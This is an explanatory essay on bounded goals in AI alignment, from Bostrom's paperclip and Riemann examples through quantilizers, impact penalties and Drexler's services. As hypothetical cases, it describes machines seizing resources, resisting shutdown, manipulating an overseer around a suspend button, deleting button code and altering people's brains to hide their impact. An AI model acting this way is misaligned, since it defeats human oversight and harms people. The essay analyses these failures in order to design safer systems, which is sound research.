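Bostrom begins with the goal "make us smile". The machine paralyses people's faces into constant beaming smiles, which produces far more smiling than jokes or good news would. When its programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, producing the same fixed smiles.

Smiling is only a sign of what the programmers want, so they change the goal to "make us happy". Bostrom assumes that they can define happiness in code, though he thinks that this is a hard problem in itself. The machine implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. If digital copies of people counted as "us", he adds, a more efficient machine would copy their minds into computers, record one minute of drugged ecstasy and replay it for ever at high speed. Giving the machine a conscience doesn't help if its goal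 is to avoid feeling guilty, because it can delete the part of itself that produces guilt.

The same goal can be harmless at one level of ability and disastrous at another. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being good company and earning money, and it gets steadily better at all three. Then it becomes capable enough to make the sponsor happy by wiring up their brain. The AI's goal never changed, but its good record did not predict this behavior.

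All of these goals are open-ended, and Bostrom expects the perverse method because it achieves the goal "to a greater degree" than ordinary methods. A cap removes that reason. Suppose the machine scores one point for each person who smiles at least once today. Lifelong paralysis then earns no more than a single smile, but reliability still matters. If a joke works on 90% of people and a brief electrical pulse to the face works on 99%, the machine uses the pulse. The cap reduces the injury from lifelong paralysis to a twitch, but the method is still perverse, and the cap doesn't limit what the machine does to reach everyone by midnight.

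### Harm from the means

Bostrom's clearest example of infrastructure profusion is a machine whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The machine converts the Solar System into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. The programmers asked for a proof or disproof, which would have been harmless. All the damage comes from building the hardware, so describing the result more clearly would not have prevented it.

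The two failures can occur together. If an AI converts the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible, the unwanted paperclips are a perverse instantiation and the factories are infrastructure profusion. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies treats infrastructure profusion as one form of perverse instantiation. Bostrom's definition permits this, since programmers don't intend to be turned into computing hardware. But the book lists the two separately, as does EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, and they call for different remedies. A machine that pursued what people mean by "happy" would not tamper with their brains, but one that understood the Riemann hypothesis perfectly could still use more hardware.

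Neither failure requires a machine that enjoys power. Katja Grace (2014), in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 12*, discusses Bostrom's chapter alongside an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker thinks such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom agrees that intelligence doesn't determine goals. His machine's only goal is to answer a mathematical question, and it takes the Solar System because the matter is useful for finding the answer.

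Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a goal limited in space. A machine whose goal concerns only its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to calculate better uses for the planet's resources and to fortify it. Once the machine can build probes that copy themselves, expansion takes so few resources that more of it might be worthwhile even with steeply diminishing returns. Bostrom grants that expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent without such technology, and that rivals complicate the argument.

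### The goal of one million paperclips

Bostrom argues that these problems can arise even with a modest target. An AI with the goal of making at least one million paperclips could build a factory and make them, but it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it would have a reason to make spares instead of halting.

Covering ordinary defects takes very few spares. If one paperclip in a thousand is faulty, making 1,001,200 leaves less than a one in a billion chance of falling short because of defects. Bostrom's machine keeps making paperclips because it also can't rule out stranger possibilities, such as that its memories of making them are false.

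Bostrom argues that asking for exactly one million paperclips, so that any extra counts as a failure, would also end in catastrophe. The machine stops production but keeps counting the paperclips and inspecting each one for defects. It builds an unlimited amount of computing hardware in case it has overlooked some obscure way it could have failed. This incentive to check a finished task endlessly later became known as the over-verification problem.

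The doubt never reaches zero because, by Bayes' theorem, an observation can rule out a possibility completely only if the observation could not have occurred had that possibility been true. A machine with false memories or a faulty counter could still see the number 1,000,000, so seeing it doesn't rule out either fault.

It doesn't follow that another check is always worth making. If the machine is hallucinating so thoroughly that every count comes to one million, the next count will too, so recounting can't reduce its doubt about that possibility. Bostrom therefore also has to claim that some available action would make failure less likely. With more hardware, the machine might think of new checks that would do this. This is plausible for a very capable machine but not certain, and Bostrom concludes only that continued action would "quite possibly" always have a higher expected utility than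 halting.

### What one more check is worth

Suppose the machine assigns a 99.9% probability to having made exactly one million paperclips. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so halting has an expected utility of 0.999. Recounting doesn't lower its score, catches nine errors in ten and never raises a false alarm, and the machine can correct any error it finds. Recounting therefore has an expected utility of 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.9999, so the machine recounts. The gain comes entirely from correcting errors, so if the machine could no longer change the number of paperclips, recounting would reduce its uncertainty without making success more likely.

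If the recounts are independent, a second recount reduces the chance of failure to one in 100,000 and a third to one in a million. Each recount increases the chance of success by a tenth as much as the one before, but the increase is never zero, so a machine that loses nothing by recounting never stops.

In practice, a fault in the counter would affect every recount, so the machine would soon need new instruments, more computers, and land and electricity for them. Suppose the next check of this kind would raise the probability of success by one in a million, but would also have a one in ten thousand chance of provoking people to shut the machine down and melt the paperclips, which would count as failure. The expected gain is 0.000001 and the expected loss is about 0.0001, a hundred times as much, so the machine stops.

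Now suppose the machine becomes powerful enough to reduce the chance of successful interference to one in ten million. The expected loss falls to 0.0000001, a tenth of the gain, and the machine resumes checking even though its goal and its caution haven't changed. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his assumption that the machine has a decisive strategic advantage. While people can still stop the machine, it may have a good reason to leave its finished work alone, but that reason weakens and eventually disappears as the machine becomes harder to stop.

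Whether the weaker machine would try to gain such power depends on what threatens its success. If the only remaining threat is a one in a million chance of a miscount, all future checks together can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million, and a bid for power that is more likely than that to backfire would be foolish. But if the paperclips have to keep existing, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will eventually recycle them, the power to prevent this could raise its chance of success by up to 1%, which is 10,000 times as much as the checks could.

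A goal of having made a million paperclips at some point gives the machine no reason to guard them. But it also removes the deterrent against provoking people, because nobody can undo the fact that the paperclips once existed, and a machine that is already almost certain to succeed has almost nothing to lose.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that having something can be useful to an agent even when trying to get it would be irrational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Likewise, more hardware would be useful to the paperclip machine, but getting it might not be worth the risk.

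Gallow also warns against assuming that costs will be low for a superintelligence. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes this is already assuming something about what the agent wants. But Bostrom's example specifies the machine's only goal. The only cost to the machine is a lower probability of having its million paperclips, not the land, electricity or human lives it uses up.

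Penalising activity would therefore make a large difference. If each recount in the example subtracted 0.00001 from the score, the machine would stop after two, because the third would add only 0.000009. Bostrom allows for such remedies, writing that the machine has no reason to stop unless its motivation system is of a special kind or its goal penalises excessively wide-ranging effects on the world. His argument therefore applies mainly to limits on amount. He says it is much easier to convince oneself that one has found a solution than to find one, but he doesn't claim that none exists.

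### Other aims and extra conditions

People don't keep checking a finished task forever. The critic who named the over-verification problem, writing after Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, gives two reasons: some human goals, such as preserving biodiversity, conflict with using up every available resource, and checking one goal takes time away from the others.

Having several goals isn't enough to stop a machine from taking everything, though. The critic imagines one whose goals are to own an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch. Once it has all three, it has nothing else to do, and since any of them could be fake, it has a reason to convert the Earth into hardware for detecting counterfeits. Adding an open-ended goal would give the machine something else to do, but that goal could cause the original problem. The machine needs a goal that conflicts with taking everything, such as preserving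 biodiversity.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* tried to write such a conflict into the request by asking the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The commenter thought this request could have no perverse instantiation, and argued that a machine that couldn't understand these conditions couldn't be expected to understand "make ten paperclips" either.

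The conditions do address over-verification, since converting the planet into hardware would break them. The comparison with paperclips is less convincing. A simple camera system could count ten paperclips, but deciding whether the world is "going on as usual" takes judgement. Sensible people might disagree about whether a new factory that puts an old one out of business has disturbed the world.

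Other commenters proposed capping the machine's energy use or processing time, or confining it to a certain area. Any of these limits would prevent checking on a planetary scale if it covered everything the machine did, including the work of any other machine it built or hired.

### Settling for good enough

Bostrom also considers a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above a set threshold instead of seeking the best. He describes two ways to build one and objects to each for different reasons.

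One fix is to widen the goal so that any number of paperclips between 999,000 and 1,001,000 counts as success. But the machine still can't be certain that the number is within that range, and it still prefers a higher probability of success to a lower one, so it keeps counting.

The other option is to use the threshold as a stopping rule, like the delivery robot that took the first plan with a 95% chance of success. If the machine applies the same rule after production, it has no reason to recount endlessly, because stopping when it is 99.9% sure already meets the threshold. Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees a sensible plan. The first plan the machine finds might be the one that makes success most likely. That plan would easily pass the 95% test, and the machine would adopt it without looking further.

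This shows that such a satisficer could cause a catastrophe, but not that it probably would. How likely that is depends on the order in which the machine considers plans, which Bostrom leaves open. If it starts with the ways people normally make paperclips, its first adequate plan will be to build a factory. If it starts with the plans that are shortest to describe, "do whatever makes success most likely" might come up very early. Later researchers have tried to control which plans a satisficer considers.

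At this point in his summary for IEET, Danaher admits he doesn't know what to make of it all. Bostrom seems to think the risks remain significant however far-fetched the possibilities are, and Danaher isn't sure what standard to judge them by. This is a fair complaint about the 95% rule, where the danger depends on a guess about which plan comes first. It is less fair to the argument about recounting, where the far-fetched possibilities matter because the machine itself acts on them, as an expected utility maximiser does when it has nothing else at stake.

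### A quart of milk

Limits on time are more promising. Grace suggested in 2014 that short time horizons, and goals that need few resources, should make building infrastructure or improving its own intelligence less worthwhile for a machine than doing the task directly. She also mentioned risk-averse preferences, but these would not help with the paperclip goal. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the safest plan is the one most likely to succeed, which the machine would already choose.

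Gallow gives the best-known example of a goal that leaves no time for preparation. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for her to improve her own mind, develop advanced technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

Gallow offers the example only to show that such goals exist. He says their existence does not challenge the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is about what is likely over a wide range of goals. He then examines that thesis with formal results.

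The critic who named the over-verification problem objects that Sia would fetch the milk and then convert the Earth into hardware to confirm that she had fetched it. The phrase "as soon as possible" makes late milk worth less, but still worth something. Suppose that milk arriving after *t* minutes scores 10/*t*, and that Sia is 99.9% sure that she delivered it after ten minutes, for a score of 1. If a check would catch nine failures in ten and let her deliver replacement milk after 1,000 minutes, for a score of 0.01, it would add 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000009 to her expected score. This gain is tiny, but no other action would add more.

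### After the deadline

The critic proposes combining a limit on amount with a fixed deadline, as in "deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes" or "make a million paperclips today". Once the deadline has passed, the machine has either succeeded or failed, and no later action can change the outcome.

A recount loses its value once the midnight deadline has passed. Suppose it is one minute past midnight, and the machine is 99.9% sure that it had exactly one million paperclips at midnight. A recount has a 99.91% chance of finding nothing wrong, which would raise the machine's confidence to about 99.99%, and a 0.09% chance of revealing an error, which would reduce it to zero. The probability-weighted average is still 99.9%. A recount before midnight could have improved the chance of success, because the machine could have corrected any error it found.

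This works only if the machine's score depends on the paperclips and not on its confidence that it made them. If its score rises with its confidence, it still has a reason to keep checking that it succeeded, and possibly to deceive itself.

Bostrom's point about certainty also applies to clocks, because the machine can't be completely sure that midnight has passed. If there is a one in a billion chance that its clock is fast and it still has time to correct an error, a recount adds slightly less than one in a trillion to the probability of success. A pure maximiser with nothing else at stake would still recount, but even a tiny penalty for activity would now stop it. A project that takes years would help only if the clock were wrong by years.

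Even a machine with a perfect clock would have no positive reason to halt at midnight, because from then on switching itself off and digging up the city would score the same. Its behavior would then depend on how it breaks ties, so its makers would be wise to make inactivity the default.

The critic thinks a repeated goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, also avoids the problem. Taking over the Earth to look for mistakes in this year's count might trigger a geological disaster, anger a Creator who might exist, or provoke people to resist. Any of these could ruin next year's production, and each is more likely than a miscount that has survived thousands of recounts.

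This may well stop the recounting, but it relies on the same balance of risks as the earlier example, and a stronger machine is at less risk from human resistance. A yearly goal also gives the machine a lasting reason to avoid being shut down. Suppose it scores one point for each successful year and people have a 1% chance each year of closing the factory for good. It can then expect about 39 successful years over the next 50. Removing people's ability to close the factory would add about 11 to that total, far more than the machine could gain from any recount. With a single deadline, the machine has no such reason to avoid shutdown once the deadline has passed.

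### Before the deadline

Even with a single deadline, the machine can take extreme precautions beforehand. Suppose the goal is to have at least one million paperclips by midnight, and each factory in the area could produce the whole order but has an independent 1% chance of breaking down. Using one factory gives a 99% chance of success, two give 99.99% and three give 99.9999%. If the second and third factories normally make syringes for hospitals, the machine still has a reason to seize them, unless their owners' resistance would put the order at greater risk than a breakdown.

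The deadline does rule out some of Bostrom's scenarios. A factory that takes a month to build is useless to a machine with only a day, and so is a probe to another star. The protection this gives depends on how much the machine can do in a day, which would be very little for an ordinary factory controller and perhaps a great deal for a machine with a decisive strategic advantage. Since nothing after midnight counts toward its goal, the machine also has no reason to leave the syringe factories working or save electricity for the hospitals.

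## The cauldron example and designs that limit effort, 2011 to 2020

Yudkowsky and Soares both took up bounded goals directly. Each gave a talk to introduce MIRI's work to outsiders, and each talk opens with a goal that looks as modest as a goal can be. MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of Yudkowsky's, which he gave at Stanford University in 2016. Soares gave his at Google in 2017. Both use Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom were a computer program, its utility function might be:

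U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if the cauldron is empty

Yudkowsky contrasts this with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. A robot that followed the First Law strictly would have to manage everything within its reach, because someone is always at risk. The cauldron function concerns only one cauldron, yet the broom in the film still floods the workshop. Yudkowsky admits that a cartoon is not evidence, but he thinks a sufficiently advanced machine with this function could plausibly do the same.

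In the transcript of his talk published by MIRI, Soares finds two faults in the function. The function omits things Mickey cares about, and the broom maximises its expected value. As examples of what is missing, Soares scores a flooded workshop at −10, a funny outcome at +0.2 and a death at −1,000,000, and says the full list would be much longer.

Soares grants that the function is bounded and that the broom doesn't earn a point for every bucket. But like Bostrom's paperclip machine, the broom can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it might keep adding water in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. In his view, maximising the expectation "makes the goal open-ended".

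The two faults do much more damage together than separately. Suppose another pail would raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%, with a 1% chance of flooding the workshop. On the broom's function, the pail is worth 0.0009, so the broom pours it. If the function also scored a flood at −10, the pail would be worth 0.0009 − 0.1, or about −0.1, and the broom would stop. It would also stop if it kept the faulty function but ignored the last tenth of a percentage point. Mickey can therefore either list everything that matters or limit the broom's effort. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had argued that nobody could write the list, and most of the designs in the following years try to limit effort instead.

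*Task (AI goal)* is an article on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment. It tries to define the kind of goal Mickey had. A "task" is a goal that a machine can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. A function that gives 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm doesn't qualify, because a maximiser would put unlimited effort into making sure that it was. The rule "accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron" seems to qualify, because using more effort doesn't make a plan count as better. According to the article, this rule still doesn't forbid flooding the workshop, or destroying the world after 1pm.

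Maximising the probability of a full cauldron also gives the broom a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't refill the cauldron while it is off. One proposed repair gives the broom a score of 1 for suspending itself if someone presses a button. If the broom expects to be more reliable at suspending itself than at filling the cauldron, it has a reason to trick Mickey into pressing the button, and if it expects the reverse, it has a reason to stop him from pressing it. A further repair adds a compensating amount to the suspension score, so that the best expected score is the same whether or not he presses the button. The broom then has no reason to influence whether he presses it, but it behaves as if nobody will. It would be willing to delete the code connected to the button, or to build helpers that ignore the button. Both speakers described this as an unsolved problem.

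### Task-directed AGI

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought limited tasks were a sensible aim for researchers. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above human level, that carries out a series of limited orders from people. Bostrom called this kind of system a genie. The alternative is his "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative.

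A task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe for several reasons. It can ask its users questions before and during a task. It needs only enough power for that task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Explaining to it what counts as an acceptable cure for cancer would be difficult, but may be simpler than explaining everything that people value. Arbital suggests that aiming for such a system might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The main drawback is that its users would have continuing power over it and might misuse it.

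Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, set a test: build a machine that people can safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. Most of the difficulty comes from an unstated condition, that the machine should "just" paint the cars pink. It must not paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car, or use cheap white paint under pink lighting. If it builds tiny self-replicating machines, they must stop after the last car is painted, and an abort button must stop them as well as the machine that built them. Yudkowsky divided the test into research problems that he thought were ready for technical work.

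Limiting the machine's powers would help with several of these problems. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky prefers a machine that never runs a dangerous search to one that runs the search and has to return a safe answer. But greater power is useful for almost any task, so the incentive to gain it would arise in many places, and the designers would have to remove it from each. The machine may also be able to use its more general abilities to derive one that the designers left out.

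Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that restricting a machine to explicit orders would make it much safer. He compared it with a system that predicts what its user would order and acts on the prediction. The restricted machine needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The predictor will make mistakes, but even a mediocre one should predict that its user wouldn't order something that would obviously kill him. Christiano also saw little hope that a direct rule such as "do no harm" could work without predicting what the user would regard as harm.

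Yudkowsky replied that he could more easily imagine a cautious machine making a burrito with few side effects than one correctly predicting everything people would think about the long-term effects of machine-made burritos. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build. He also suspected that an extreme search would find plans that a user would approve by mistake. This part of the disagreement is about whether the predictor's plans come from ordinary human choices or from a search for whatever earns approval, so it again concerns premise 3 of the genie argument.

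In 2017, Soares said that precision is a virtue in safety-critical software, so developers should begin with limited goals instead of trying to solve all of morality. But he also said that he couldn't make a smarter-than-human system put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, even with an arbitrarily large computer, and MIRI thought nobody else yet knew how to specify a bounded task either.

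### Satisficers that might become maximisers

The 95% rule makes the broom a satisficer, a machine that accepts any plan that is good enough. Bostrom objected that the first adequate plan it finds might be an extreme one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) had already suggested an extreme plan that such a machine could easily find, which is to turn itself into a maximiser.

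Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines a satisficer that values each paperclip at 1 and has a target of 9. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser with the same values would do at least as well, because it would copy the satisficer's decisions wherever those were best and improve on them elsewhere. So if the satisficer can reach its target by some complicated plan, it can also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to the maximiser. This may be simpler for a machine that can edit its own code.

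The title overstates the conclusion. The argument shows that a satisficer would find it acceptable to become a maximiser, not that it would prefer to. A satisficer that has already found an adequate plan for a paperclip factory has no reason to look further.

A commenter constructed a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximiser. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, he offers ten. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser, she would hold out for the ten and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one. Another commenter pointed out that if she chose a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the nine.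 But she would then be behaving like a maximiser.

The example works because nine is the most that anyone can expect from this game. With a target of 8.5, Sally could have remained a satisficer. A target close to the best a machine could achieve leaves it little room to settle for less, so a designer who wants a moderate satisficer should set a target that ordinary methods easily reach.

Another comment shows that "satisficer" is ambiguous. Suppose a gamble offers a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts the gamble even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. If paperclips beyond the ninth earned no credit, the gamble would be worth almost nothing, and the machine would reject it. But a machine that maximises this capped score has the same reason to keep checking its work as the broom has to keep adding water. Combining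 the two limits avoids both problems. A machine that gives no credit beyond nine paperclips and accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 8.5 would reject the gamble and have no reason to keep checking its work.

This machine could still build a maximiser. Arbital's *Mild optimization* calls satisficing "reflectively consistent", because building another satisficer meets a satisficer's standard, but not "reflectively stable", because building something that optimises much harder may meet that standard equally well. Taking away the satisficer's access to its own code doesn't prevent this, since it could build the maximiser as a separate machine. One commenter on Armstrong's post worried most about that case, because the separate machine might go on gathering resources after the satisficer's goal was met. Similarly, a person who wants to save effort might put a bounded amount of effort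 into building an AI to do their work.

### Quantilizers

A satisficer is dangerous because its rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan it will take. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed choosing at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of actions that its makers trust, such as those a person doing the job might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. If *q* is 100%, it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest expected utility that the person might ever take.

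The design comes with a guarantee about harm, even if the utility function ignores the harm completely. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, and let *C*(*a*) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The expected harm from the trusted distribution is then:

*c* = the sum of *D*(*a*) × *C*(*a*) over all actions

The quantilizer discards all but a fraction *q* of the probability and scales up the rest so that it adds to 1. Scaling up means dividing by *q*, so no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*, and:

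expected harm = the sum of *Q*(*a*) × *C*(*a*) ≤ the sum of *D*(*a*) × *C*(*a*) / *q* = *c*/*q*

Suppose a human courier does something lethal on one delivery in a million. A delivery robot that quantilizes over the courier's behavior with *q* = 1% will do something lethal on at most one delivery in 10,000. The risk is that high only if all the lethal deliveries are among the fastest 1%. If speed has nothing to do with safety, the risk remains one in a million. The limit applies even to harms that the designers didn't think of, so it answers premise 6 of the genie argument in a way that no list of conditions could.

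A smaller *q* weakens the guarantee but makes the machine better at hard tasks. The table adds a task that the trusted person would complete only once in 10,000 attempts.

| *q* | Highest possible chance of a harm that was one in a million | Highest possible chance of success at a task that was one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
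| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | nearly certain |

A quantilizer can therefore do slightly unusual things fairly safely, but it can't reliably do something extraordinary unless it is also allowed to make rare harms much more likely. The same arithmetic applied to the Outcome Pump, which could make a harm at most 1/*p* times as likely, where *p* was the chance that the wish would have come true anyway. Because the pump always grants the wish, this limit is higher for less likely wishes. A quantilizer's designer sets the limit directly, and the quantilizer fails if the task is too hard to achieve within it.

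The design also partly answers Armstrong. If people in the trusted distribution almost never build a maximiser to do a job for them, a quantilizer will seldom do so either, however well the plan scores. But if they routinely pass their work to powerful software, delegation is an ordinary action and the bound does little to prevent it.

Repetition is a more serious weakness. If a robot has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something lethal on each delivery, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 deliveries. Quantilizing each step of a plan separately is worse. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual choices in a row, and the trusted person has a one in a thousand chance of making each, so they cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If *q* is 1% at each step, each choice can become a hundred times as likely, which raises the chance of disaster to as much as one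 in a hundred. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that finds a suitable policy in a reasonable time. The computation, at least, is not much harder than ordinary optimisation.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what the makers need to know about the people they trust. Knowing that those people's behavior is acceptable on average isn't enough. Suppose half of a courier's runs do 100 units of good that the score ignores, and the other half do 100 units of harm. The average is zero, so the courier seems harmless, but if the harmful runs are faster, a quantilizer will select only those. Carey shows that the guarantee holds if the unscored benefits have a ceiling, and that without one, a quantilizer can do arbitrarily badly.

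Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but was scored on how far right it was. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forwards but was scored on how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table indefinitely, which the designer didn't want. The trusted distributions came from 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human runs, respectively. Carey compared quantilizers with a program that imitated all the runs and with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to get a high score.

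The reinforcement-learning agents all scored well but performed the tasks badly. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, and the hopping robot leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks, but they substantially outperformed plain imitation only on the hopping task, with *q* = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates a true quantilizer, which may be part of the reason. The results support the claim that limiting optimisation prevents absurd behavior, but they are much weaker evidence that a quantilizer is more useful than a good imitator.

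### Impact penalties

Quantilizers limit how hard the machine searches. An impact penalty leaves the search alone and changes the goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the general form as:

U = u − μR

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* measures how much the machine changes the world, and μ sets how much that change matters. They recommend a bounded *u* whose maximum is fairly easy to approach, and an unbounded *R*. An unbounded *u* could outweigh the penalty, just as a steep enough distance score outweighed the regret button in the burning building. A cap on amount is much more useful with a penalty than alone, because the cap keeps the possible gain from extreme measures small and the penalty lowers the machine's total score for taking them.

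Choosing what *R* should measure is much harder. In 2016, Yudkowsky considered several options. If the machine counted the things its action disturbs, all of its actions would carry the same penalty once it learned that, because of gravity, moving anything disturbs everything else. Measuring how far each particle ends up from where it would have been if the machine had done nothing gives small disturbances less weight. But a machine that cured cancer would then have a reason to make sure that the patients died anyway, to keep the death statistics the same. And if any action will alter the weather, and so change where every air molecule is in a year's time, the penalty would do little to deter the machine from rearranging the atmosphere to serve its goal.

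Later measures are based on what remains possible instead of where everything is. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed "relative reachability" in 2018. For each possible state of the world, it compares how easily the machine could bring that state about now with how easily it could have if it had done nothing, and averages the losses. Moving a chair adds almost no penalty because the machine can move it back, but breaking a vase adds a large one because the machine can no longer reach any state with an intact vase.

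Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces states with goals. The designer gives the machine a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. The penalty for an action is the total change, up or down, in how well the machine could achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing. Leaving out a factor that adjusts for scale, the score is:

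task score − λ × the sum of |value attainable after acting − value attainable after doing nothing|

Suppose the broom's auxiliary goals are to shelve the books, sweep the floor and light the fire. If it does nothing, its chances of achieving them are 90%, 80% and 70%. Filling the cauldron carefully lowers the chance of lighting the fire to 68%, because some water splashes on the firewood, for a total change of 0.02. Flooding the workshop lowers the three chances to 40%, 60% and 10%, a total change of 1.3. With λ = 0.1, careful filling scores 0.999 − 0.002 = 0.997. A flood might raise the probability of a full cauldron to 0.9999, but it would score only 0.9999 − 0.13, or about 0.87, even though none of the auxiliary goals is about water.

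AUP also penalizes gains in ability. If the broom made a hundred more brooms and its chances at all three goals rose to 99%, the total change would be 0.57, and the penalty would far outweigh any small gain in the probability of a full cauldron. AUP would heavily penalize disabling an off switch that Mickey is about to use, because the broom would keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. Instrumental convergence helps the designer here, because if resources and survival help with nearly every goal, an attempt to gain them will change the broom's chances at almost any set of goals.

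Experiments in simple simulated environments support this. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that AUP agents completed their tasks and avoided side effects even when the auxiliary goals were random and so carried no information about what the designer wanted. This is encouraging, because nobody had to list the side effects. But in a small simulated world, a few random goals can depend on almost everything. In the real world, injuring a person might not change the broom's chances of shelving books, sweeping floors or lighting fires, and then AUP would not penalize the injury.

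The broom's choice also depends on the size of λ. It fills the cauldron carefully if λ is between about 0.0007 and 50, floods the workshop if λ is lower, and does nothing if λ is higher. The range is wide because a careful method is available and is nearly as reliable as flooding. If the best harmless plan had only a 5% chance of filling the cauldron, the smallest λ that prevents the flood would be about a thousand times larger. The designer would therefore need to know roughly how good the harmless plans were before choosing λ.

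A machine could also pursue a flawed impact measure too hard. It might look for strange ways to reduce its measured impact in the twentieth decimal place. Yudkowsky suggested that it might alter people's brains so that they didn't notice what it had done. Arbital therefore recommends combining the designs: a small and clearly achievable goal, a penalty on impact, and a machine that settles for doing fairly well on both. Each guards against some of the others' failures, but the machine would still accept an extreme plan that satisfied all three.

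### Work since 2020

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the proposals for impact penalties and still found a formal definition of low impact "elusive", especially one that engineers could build into an AI system. They nevertheless defend the aim, arguing that a machine that performs a difficult task and does nothing else would be useful and safe, without its makers having to describe everything people value.

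Other researchers returned to satisficing. The forum collection *Mild Optimization* includes *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023), by Clément Dumas and Jobst Heitzig, and a research project called SatisfIA, which Heitzig announced the following month. An aspiration-based agent tries to hit a given level of expected reward instead of exceeding it. If its aspiration is 9 and the available actions are worth 6 and 12, it can toss a coin to choose between them. Unlike Armstrong's satisficer, it prefers a plan that just reaches the target to one that far exceeds it, so becoming a maximiser would usually count as a failure. But two plans with the same expected reward can have very different side effects, so the agent still needs another criterion for choosing between them.

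Work on AUP continued into 2026. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. It proposes adjusting λ during operation to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen level. This suits tasks that a machine repeats many times, where people can detect and survive its failures. It would suit a delivery robot much better than a machine whose first serious mistake might leave no chance for correction.

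## The case that bounded goals escape the argument, 2019 to 2022

Quantilizers and impact penalties were ways of making a powerful maximiser safe to use on a small task. K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone would need to start with such a machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each performing a limited task. Since developing new services is also a service, the whole collection could eventually do anything that a single general machine could. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he described a service as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

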